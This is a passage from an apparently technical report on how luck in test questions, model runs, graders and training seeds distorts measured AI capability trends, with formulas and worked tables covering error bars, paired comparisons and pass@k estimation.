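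If the number of new models entering each period or the noise grows over time, the whole measured line is too steep. The table shows the effect of a gradual change over two years while true capability rises by one point a month.

| Change over two years | Lift at the start | Lift at the end | Measured pace (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10 models a month, noise of 2 points) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.00 |
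| Models a month rise from 10 to 40 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.05 |
| Noise rises from 1 point to 2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.08 |
| Noise falls from 2 points to 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.92 |

Quadrupling the number of models adds 1.1 points to the lift. Over the same two years true capability rises by 24 points, so the measured pace is only about 5% too fast. It would be about 9% too fast if the growth in entry took one year instead of two, or if capability rose by only half a point a month. The measured frontier stays this steep only while the number of models keeps multiplying. Once that number stops growing, the slope returns to normal, but the measured frontier remains 1.1 points higher and crosses thresholds about a month earlier than it would have with ten models.

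Gembris and colleagues compare a growing number of participants to a compressed time axis. If twice as many equally good athletes compete each year, one year offers as many chances for a lucky record as two years did before. In *Globalization and the Rate of Technological Progress*, Munasinghe, O'Flaherty and Danninger (2001) tried to separate the effect of more competitors from that of better equipment and training, using more than a century of track and field records. They concluded that better equipment and training had done more to speed up record breaking than the arrival of competitors from more countries.

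Changes in noise can affect the measured trend more than changes in the number of new models, and noise may be falling for AI models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates capability on a single scale from many benchmarks. Its median standard error is 0.097 for 2026 models, about half the 0.197 for 2024 models, mainly because testers now run leading models on more benchmarks. If measurement noise at the frontier has also halved, that drop would make the measured trend too shallow and could more than cancel the effect of a fourfold increase in the number of new models.

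Changing the test can also change a trend's slope. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of seven AI systems on two versions of METR's task-length test. A system that scored twice as high as another on the old version typically scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one. Combining old scores for early models with new scores for later ones could make the trend look steeper than on either version alone. With only seven systems, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from almost no change in slope to nearly twice the estimated change.

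## How much does a score change when the same model is tested again?

When a model is tested repeatedly on the same 30 to 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is often two to five percentage points. On tests of about 10,000 questions or more, it is only about 0.2 points. New questions of the same kind would often change the score by more, and rerunning the same questions can't measure that variation.

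Five things can change the score of a finished model: the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers, the prompt and tools, the computers and software that run the test, and the grader. The first two, which we call item sampling error and run variance, are measurement noise. The prompt and tools are part of a test's stated conditions rather than noise. Computer faults and grading errors count as noise only if they would differ on a retest.

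### Luck in the questions and in the answers

Suppose a test has n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, and a model gets a share p of them right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and true capability, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Questions | Standard error at a score of 60% (points) | 95% interval at 60% (points) | Standard error at a score of 90% (points) |
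|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | ±13.6 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.8 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | ±1.8 | 0.5 |

This formula combines item sampling error with the randomness of a single run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. A model has some probability of answering each question correctly. The questions differ in this probability, and the answer to any one question is partly random. The two variances add up:

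variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

In Miller's example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance comes from randomness in the model's answers. On a 100-question test, the standard error is 5.0 points. If testers run every question four times and average the results, it falls to 3.5 points. More repeats can't bring it below 2.9 points, because the questions stay the same.

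Adding new tasks therefore reduces noise more than repeating the same ones. Under the same assumptions, five attempts at each of 50 tasks give a standard error of 4.8 points. One attempt at each of 250 tasks gives 3.2 points and costs about as much to run, but it requires writing 200 more tasks.

Testers sometimes try to remove run variance by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely word. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose the questions in the example are true-or-false. At temperature zero, the model would always get a question right if its chance of answering correctly had been above one half, and always get it wrong otherwise. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error on 100 questions is still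 5.0 points, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

### What reruns have found

Few developers published error bars for question-and-answer tests when Miller wrote in 2024. That year, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, by Madaan and colleagues, measured how much scores on common benchmarks vary between seeds and training checkpoints. Since then, several groups have run the same models many times or put an interval around every score.

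*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on mathematics. It ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. It then tested a larger group under standard conditions, with ten runs per model on the smallest benchmarks. One of these, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points.

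Hochlehnert and colleagues write that standard deviations between runs range from 5 to 15 points. The standard deviations in their own results for the larger group are lower, mostly between 2 and 9 points on AIME'24, with a median of 3.9. The 5 to 15 point range may describe the gap between a model's best and worst runs. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the median standard deviation is 0.8 points.

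Even 3.9 points of variation between runs can raise the measured capability frontier. If ten equally good models each took AIME'24 once, this variation alone would put the highest score about six points above their true score on average.

Some published improvements disappeared in the retest. The developers of the Open-RS models, which were made by further training a small DeepSeek model, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten runs on AIME'24, the original model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same DeepSeek model, did improve. It averaged 37.0% on AIME'24, and on AIME'25 it averaged 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for the original.

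Scores vary much less between runs on tests with more questions. In *Jais 3*, the Jais Team (2026) ran each of its six Arabic-centred models three times per benchmark, varying only the seed. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below one point. The largest was 4.2 points, on a test with 100 questions about long documents. The standard deviation averaged 3.1 points across models on that test, 1.3 on a culture test with 180 questions, and 0.2 or less on the larger benchmarks.

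Three runs give only a rough idea of how much a model's score varies between runs. If the errors are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With 30 runs, the range narrows to 0.8 to 1.3 times.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) used 30 runs to test 12 models and ten reasoning strategies, which are procedures for using a model, such as searching through several partial answers. The six tasks had 50 to 109 items each. In 19 of about 120 combinations, the standard deviation between runs was at least four points.

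In one test of questions that require facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored the second-best in 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored the second-best in 88%. If the scores are roughly normal, a 77% win rate means that the better strategy's true lead is about one standard deviation of a single run. Someone who ran each strategy once would pick the wrong one almost a quarter of the time.

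For three strategies that Potatmitis and colleagues tested with GPT-4.1 Nano, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. This may be because the strategies themselves make random choices. Providers' servers could also contribute, for example by processing requests in different batches, which can slightly change the numbers a model computes.

Stronger models' scores tend to vary less between runs. In three pairs of OpenAI models from the same family, the larger model had a higher average score and a narrower spread. The small models in these studies may therefore be a poor guide to how much scores vary for the leading models of late 2026. However, letting models reason more did not reliably reduce the spread.

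### Why reruns can make a score look too certain

A score can be imprecise even when it varies little between runs, as *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark tests models that interpret images and video from fixed cameras. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of its scores was below 0.5 points on all five tasks they repeated.

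Bhat and colleagues then estimated item sampling error with a bootstrap. For each model and task, they drew a new set of questions at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the scores to get a 95% interval.

On a 163-item task of judging whether an event really happened in a video, Qwen3-VL-8B's score had a standard deviation of 0.31 points between runs. Its bootstrap interval was ±7.6 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 3.9 points, more than 12 times the standard deviation between runs. Bhat and colleagues conclude that repeated runs can't be used to decide whether two models differ, because every run uses the same items.

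Item sampling error matters even when scores vary a lot between runs. The small DeepSeek model in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs on AIME'24. For its average score of 28.7% on 30 questions, the formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points, so run variance is only about a third of the total variance. Even with unlimited runs on the same 30 problems, the average would still typically be 6.7 points away from the model's true capability on problems of this kind.

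We only need to account for run variance when we measure how well a model does on these particular 30 problems. To make a claim about its mathematical ability in general, or to claim that it has reached a capability threshold, we also have to account for item sampling error.

### Prompts, hardware and faults

Changing the prompt can shift a score more than either kind of luck. Potatmitis and colleagues rewrote their prompts to make the required answer format clearer, and improved the software that reads the answers. With GPT-4.1 Nano, the average score for simply asking the question rose from 10.6% to 31.3%. The averages for all the other strategies also rose, but the variation between runs stayed about the same. Thirty runs with the original prompts would have given a precise estimate, but one about 20 points below what the model could achieve.

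Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature could move an average score by up to 15 points on their small benchmarks. Limiting the length of answers also lowered scores, because models ran out of space before they finished. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each model. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it means the tester is again picking the highest of several noisy scores, which biases the result upward. If they try 11 equally good temperatures on AIME'24, with ten runs each and a standard deviation of five points between runs, the highest average will be about 2.5 points too high.

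Hardware is harder to control. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one small model's average score on AIME'24 differed by up to eight points between clusters. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs. With ten runs per cluster and a standard deviation of six points between runs, the highest and lowest averages from five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4.4 points.

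They also compared two software packages for running tests, with three runs of each model. One model averaged 26.6% on both, while another averaged 22.2% on one and 17.7% on the other. With so few runs, luck could explain the 4.5-point gap.

Some faults produce the same wrong score every time. Bhat and colleagues found that the largest version of the model Cosmos-Reason2 scored 4.4% at locating objects in images, while a smaller version scored 83.9%. They attribute the low score to a fault in how that version formatted its answers. Rerunning the test at temperature zero would probably give the same result.

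Faults that lower scores usually have little effect on a frontier chart, since another model is likely to have the top score. A fault that marks wrong answers as right is more serious, because the inflated score can become the top score.

### The grader

Many tests now use a language model to grade answers, and its grades can depend on what it sees besides the answer. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which several language-model agents search Korean policy reports and answer questions about them. In one run, two versions of the system gave word-for-word identical answers to all 100 questions. The grader also saw a record of how each version had worked, and one record included an extra check of the answer. The grader gave the two versions different marks for correctness on five questions, each time favouring the one with the extra check.

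Khoeurn and colleagues later regraded their system and a simpler rival without showing the grader these records. Their system had led by 0.060 in correctness on a scale from 0 to 2, but after regrading it trailed by 0.010. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from a tie. The regrading also used a different server and removed the lists of sources, so the records may not explain the whole change.

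A grader can also fail to return a usable mark. In another part of the study, with a different language model writing the answers, five of 600 grades were missing. All five were for the multi-agent system's answers to the same two questions. The system trailed its rival by 0.137 if those answers deserved zero and by 0.103 if they deserved full marks. Testers who drop failed grades are in effect assuming what those grades would have been.

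Wrong answer keys affect every run in the same way, so repeating a test doesn't correct for them. The Jais Team used three language models to audit its Arabic benchmarks and removed 5.3% of the items. One question's key gave 15 as the number of NATO members, so a model that answered with the current number, 32, would be marked wrong.

A fixed grader can make a score seem more repeatable than it is. The Jais Team ran its graders at temperature zero, so its standard deviations leave out most of the randomness a grader might add. Potatmitis and colleagues say that some of the variance they measured between runs on one benchmark may have come from the language model that graded the answers.

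### When each run is expensive

Agents take many steps to finish a task, so repeated runs can be expensive. In Potatmitis and colleagues' comparison, the most expensive strategy cost about 100 times as much as the cheapest. Testers with a limited budget may run an agent only once or a few times, even though each additional step is another point where the result can change by chance.

If Khoeurn and colleagues had tested their multi-agent system only once, the extra agents would have seemed clearly worthwhile. In the first run, the system led the simpler system by 0.150 points in correctness, or 7.5% of the maximum score. In the next two runs, with the same questions and settings, its lead was 0.000 and 0.030. Its leads over three simplified versions of itself also shrank, from 0.14–0.19 in the first run to 0.00–0.11 in the later ones.

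Over three runs on the 90 questions that the reports could answer, the multi-agent system's score had a standard deviation of 3.8% of the maximum, compared with 0.6% for its rival. But adding stages doesn't always increase variance. Three versions with more stages varied less than the main one, and the main version varied much less with a different language model. Three runs are too few to tell which design is the most stable.

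The multi-agent system kept one advantage over its rival, as its answers covered more of the required points under every grading method and in every run.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, the difference between their scores is usually less noisy than their separate error bars suggest. The error they share, for instance from unusually easy questions, largely cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts the two models' scores on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. For models A and B, whose scores on individual questions have a correlation of r, the result is:

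standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

On a 200-question test, a score of about 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The difference between two models that both score about 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points if they take separate tests. If they answer the same questions, it is 3.5 points when their scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.2 points when the correlation is 0.8.

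In Bhat and colleagues' event test, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0 (±6.3 points) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.1 (±6.7 points). The intervals overlap heavily, which suggests the lead could be luck, but a paired comparison would find it statistically significant if the models' results on individual items had a correlation of about 0.6 or more.

Randomness in the models' answers weakens the correlation. Suppose the models' true chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.5 and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correlation between single right-or-wrong answers is then only about 0.17, and pairing reduces the standard error by 9%. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the randomness and makes pairing more effective.

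Miller's method also shows how many questions a test needs. Under the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point lead at the usual 5% significance level requires about 3,600 questions with one answer per question. If we knew each model's exact chance of success on every question, about 730 would be enough. Miller gives 969 for the second case, using a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12.

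Pairing doesn't help with a fixed capability threshold, where the full standard error of the model's score applies.

### When questions come in groups

The formulas so far treat questions as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may translate one question into many languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several questions wrong together. Miller adjusts for this with a clustered standard error:

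clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If the model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 math questions translated into several languages for a total of 2,500, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On the third test, RACE-H, it rose by only a tenth.

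An error bar that doesn't account for groups of related questions can make a record score that was due to luck look reliable. Miller points out that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow because they didn't account for these groups.

### Typical sizes

The table compares run variance with the full standard error of a single run, which also includes item sampling error. The full standard errors for the video tests come from Bhat and colleagues' bootstrap. The others come from applying the formula for independent questions to typical scores on each test.

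| Type of benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Full standard error of one run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests (AIME'24, AMC'23) | 30–40 | about 4, mostly 2–9 | 7–9 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (ReasonBENCH) | 50–109 | 4 or more in about a sixth of cases | up to 5–7 |
| Questions on long documents (Jais 3) | 100 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| Multi-agent question answering (MARO) | 90 | 0.6–3.8 | 4–5 |
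| Longer mathematics test (MATH500) | 500 | about 0.8 | about 2 |
| Checking events in video, temperature zero (VANTAGE-Bench) | 163 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Questions about video, temperature zero (VANTAGE-Bench) | 1,195 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Large multiple-choice exams (Jais 3) | about 10,000 or more | 0.2 or less | about 0.3 |

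## How much does luck in training change a model?

Retraining a language model with a new random seed typically changes its score on a standard benchmark by a few tenths of a point to about two points. The change can be much larger in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for abilities that models are only just large enough to learn. These figures come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, for which nobody has published comparable data.

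Unlike a lucky test run, a lucky training run can produce better weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and everyone who uses the released model benefits. Such a model belongs on the capability frontier. People are misled only if they credit the lucky gain to the training recipe or expect the next model to be equally lucky.

### What the seed fixes

A language model starts with random weights, and training adjusts them slightly after each batch of text. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same design, data and settings but different seeds produce different models.

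Each adjustment during training depends on all the earlier ones, so small differences can grow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters (weights) five times for each kind of randomness and compared the losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the standard deviation with both would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only rough estimates, but either kind of randomness alone seems to produce most of the variation.

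Models trained with different random seeds can have similar scores and still disagree on many questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

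*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation question by question, using eight seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. On a typical question, the model's probability of answering correctly had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between seeds. On the most variable tenth of questions, it was more than 21 points. Most of this variation cancels out in a benchmark score. If the questions vary independently, the score on a test of 1,000 questions, each with a standard deviation of 21 points, has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

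### How much scores vary between training runs

The largest models trained repeatedly from scratch in these studies had seven billion parameters. Madaan and colleagues trained ten of them on 210 billion tokens (word pieces), changing only the seed, which sets the starting weights. The table compares the variation in scores between seeds with the standard error of one model's score, derived from the published 95% intervals.

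| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error of one score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

Other studies of similar models give broadly consistent figures. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that changing the starting weights or reshuffling the data can move the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters by two to four points. This is a gap between runs. For comparison, the best and worst of ten seeds would typically differ by about 2.5 points if the standard deviation were 0.8 points, as on ARC-Challenge. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale,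 but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a much larger difference when they fine-tuned existing models to reason in Greek (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026). They ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and tested each model on the same 1,000 questions. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

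The paper puts sampling error at ±3.4 points and describes training variance as roughly twice that, which matches the 7.7-point range between the best and worst runs. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about two and a half times as large. With only three runs, both comparisons are rough and depend heavily on the one bad result.

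The bad run produced a worse model for this test, since luck on individual questions would rarely cause a gap of 7.5 points. But the model may not know much less than the other two. It left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and most of its losses were on logic questions. Better prompting might have recovered some of those losses.

### Is a lucky model really better?

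Training luck arguably counts as capability because developers release a particular set of weights, not an average over seeds. True capability is an average over questions and test runs but not over training seeds, because the seed is already fixed when people use the model.

However, a higher score on one benchmark doesn't prove that a seed produced a better model. Two equally capable models may answer different questions correctly, and the benchmark may happen to include more of the questions that one can answer. Only testing the models on new questions can reveal this item sampling error.

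Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 small image classifiers with the same recipe and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The network with the highest score on the first half was not above average on the second.

Jordan also derived a way to estimate how much of the variation is real. If eᵢ is the share of networks that get question i wrong, then for a test with many questions:

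real variance between models ≈ variance of their test scores − (1/n²) × sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

The last term is the variance we would see if each network's errors were independent from one question to the next. Only variance beyond this suggests that some networks are better overall. The table gives Jordan's estimates for two image classifiers and two sizes of BERT, an early language model that Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times at each size. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

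| Training | Standard deviation on the test (points) | Estimated real standard deviation (points) | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, full training | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Image classifier, short training | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuning | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Seeds therefore made little real difference when training was stable and complete, but a large one when it was short or unstable. They also mattered more on images unlike the training data. Among networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 points on sketches.

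The same reasoning applies to the results of Madaan and colleagues. Independent luck on each question can't produce a standard deviation larger than the standard error in the table. On HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and COPA, the variation between seeds is below that limit, so the ten models may have been equally capable. On BIG-Bench Hard, it is well above the limit, which suggests some models really were better at those tasks.

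### When luck gets credited to the recipe

Researchers usually want to know which recipe is best, and for that question training luck is noise even when it produces a better model. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured this noise in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), before the current generation of language models. On each of five tasks, they varied one source of randomness at a time and repeated training 200 times for each source. Starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variance, and each contributed less than the choice of data examples. The total variance was about as large as the improvements that new papers typically reported over the previous record.

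Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran into the same problem in 2026. They spent weeks trying to improve accuracy with five new sets of training data before they varied the seed. Accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points between seeds, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they didn't have the resources to run either number.

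The effect of luck in training can also be overestimated. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested 16 combinations of five design changes in a model with about 51.5 million active parameters, training each with two seeds. A standard statistical method, applied to the first set of runs alone, put the standard deviation between runs at about 0.020 units of loss. The repeated runs gave 0.0036, about a sixth as much. The first estimate was higher because it counted some real effects as noise.

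With the lower figure, Sengupta could confirm that four instead of three of the changes helped. The smallest of these gains was 0.019, more than five times the standard deviation between runs. These results cover only how well the models predict text, and a small change in loss can accompany a larger change in performance on a particular task.

A lucky model also sets a misleading standard for the next one. Suppose a recipe produces models with an average true capability of 70 and a standard deviation of two points. A developer trains ten and releases the best, which on average has a capability of 73.1. Its next recipe is one point better on average, but it trains only one model, which has a 15% chance of beating 73.1. The better recipe will therefore probably look worse.

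Random variation also limits how accurately small models can predict a larger model's scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used small models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the larger model's score fluctuated more near the end of training (correlation 0.65). Even a perfect forecast of the average score would miss the score of whichever version the developer happened to release.

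### Abilities that appear in some seeds first

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that the chance of learning such an ability often rises gradually with size, while each model either learns it or doesn't. A chart with one model per size then shows a sudden jump, at a size that depends partly on the random seed.

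Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. Successful runs first appeared when models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (attention heads combine information from different positions in the text). Success became the most common result only at larger sizes.

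They found a similar pattern in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset parts of the model at random and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. The models mainly learned to answer in the required format, so the result is weaker evidence about when models acquire knowledge.

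The more seeds researchers try, the smaller the first successful model is likely to be. If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The following example uses invented success rates.

| Model size | One run succeeds | At least one of 10 succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
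| 4 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single run has a better than even chance of succeeding only once models reach size 16. With ten runs at each size, at least one will probably succeed at size 4, and with 100 runs, at size 1. If developers doubled model size every six months, the first success would come about a year earlier with ten runs per size and about two years earlier with 100.

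This early crossing is real, unlike one caused by measurement noise, because the successful model of size 4 has the ability and will show it again on new questions. But nine out of ten models of size 4 don't have it, so another developer that copied the recipe and trained just one model would probably not get the ability.

Developers may not be able to tell from training loss that their runs will differ in this way. In the MMLU experiment, the 80 models' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, even though their MMLU results split into groups.

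### Choosing the best run or checkpoint

A developer usually has several candidates for release, including different training runs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). For example, when Anthropic assessed the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, it tested multiple checkpoints from throughout training as well as the final release candidate. Some developers also test private variants on public leaderboards.

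Choosing the candidate with the highest score gives the developer a mixture of real improvement and measurement luck. Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true capabilities and σ the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If both are normally distributed, then on average:

real gain = τ²/(τ² + σ²) × measured lead over the average candidate

Suppose a developer has ten candidates with a τ of one point. If σ is two points, the winner's measured lead averages 3.4 points, of which 0.7 points are real. With a more precise test, where σ is half a point, the measured lead falls to 1.7 points, but the real part rises to 1.4.

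Scores can vary even between checkpoints from the end of one training run. Heineman and colleagues found that ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. The best checkpoint would score about 0.85 points above the middle of that range even if the model had stopped improving.

It is unclear how much of such a gain is real. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint from fine-tuning runs, mainly in mathematics. Testing checkpoints on more questions led to better choices, but the study could not establish that the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one. Using the same questions to choose a checkpoint and to measure the gain could exaggerate the gain.

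### What is known about the largest models

Haupt and colleagues write that no one has published repeated training runs of a frontier-scale model with different seeds, and that it is uncertain whether larger models would vary less or more. The main obstacle to finding out is cost. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of limited computing power. Even after ten complete training runs, the true standard deviation could still be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. A developer that could afford ten runs would probably rather try ten different recipes.

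There is some evidence that larger models vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smallest models' predictions never did.

However, models that make similar predictions on ordinary text may still perform differently on the hardest tasks. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that seeds matter most for abilities a model is only just capable of learning, and tests of the frontier tend to concentrate on these. Also, the 7.7-point range in the Greek study came from fine-tuning, which leading developers use extensively after initial training.

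Developers may be able to estimate this variation without any extra training by measuring how much scores fluctuate between the last checkpoints of a single run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with one billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also tended to have larger fluctuations between checkpoints. The checkpoint fluctuations accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from starting weights, and 86% for data order. This relationship might not hold for much larger models or after fine-tuning.

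## Does one success in many attempts count as a capability?

One success shows that a model can produce a result, provided someone can check the result and it didn't happen by accident. But it is weak evidence about what the model will do next time. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A tester who allows ten attempts and counts any success will report a much higher score than one who allows a single attempt.

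A lucky attempt produces only its output, whereas a lucky training run produces a model that can be used again. Whether a lucky attempt should count towards the capability frontier therefore depends on how valuable its output is by itself.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Researchers call the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

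pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, pass@10 is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. It rises to 64% with 20 attempts and to over 99% with 100.

Testers don't know p and have to estimate it. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives answers that are too low on average. Its own method is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c successes. The tester then works out how often a random selection of k of these attempts would contain no success:

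estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This estimate is correct on average for any n. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) still describes it as standard for programming tests.

Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at the 5% task to estimate pass@10. If one attempt succeeds, half of all selections of ten will include it, so the selection method gives 50%. The simple formula gives 40%, which is the true value. But about 36% of the time no attempt succeeds, and both methods give zero. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the selection method gives 40% and the simple formula only 34%.

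The simple formula gives too low a result because pass@k rises steeply when p is small and then levels off. Overestimating p therefore raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers the result.

### Why the average success rate misleads

The same levelling off causes the opposite error when tasks differ in difficulty. Averaging p over all the tasks and then applying the formula gives too high a result.

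METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which means that METR expected the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the remaining third half the time. Its average success rate is 50%. Applying the formula for pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, to that average gives 99.9%. The true figure is about 67%, because more attempts don't help with tasks the model can never do. To get the correct figure, testers must calculate pass@k for each task before averaging.

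Even a model that fails every attempt at a task may be able to do it occasionally. METR now runs each task six times, and a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all six.

Epoch AI measured how much the two calculations differ on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 problems. The last column of the table applies the formula to the average success rate of 29%.

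| Runs | Problems solved at least once | If every problem had a 29% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99.9% |

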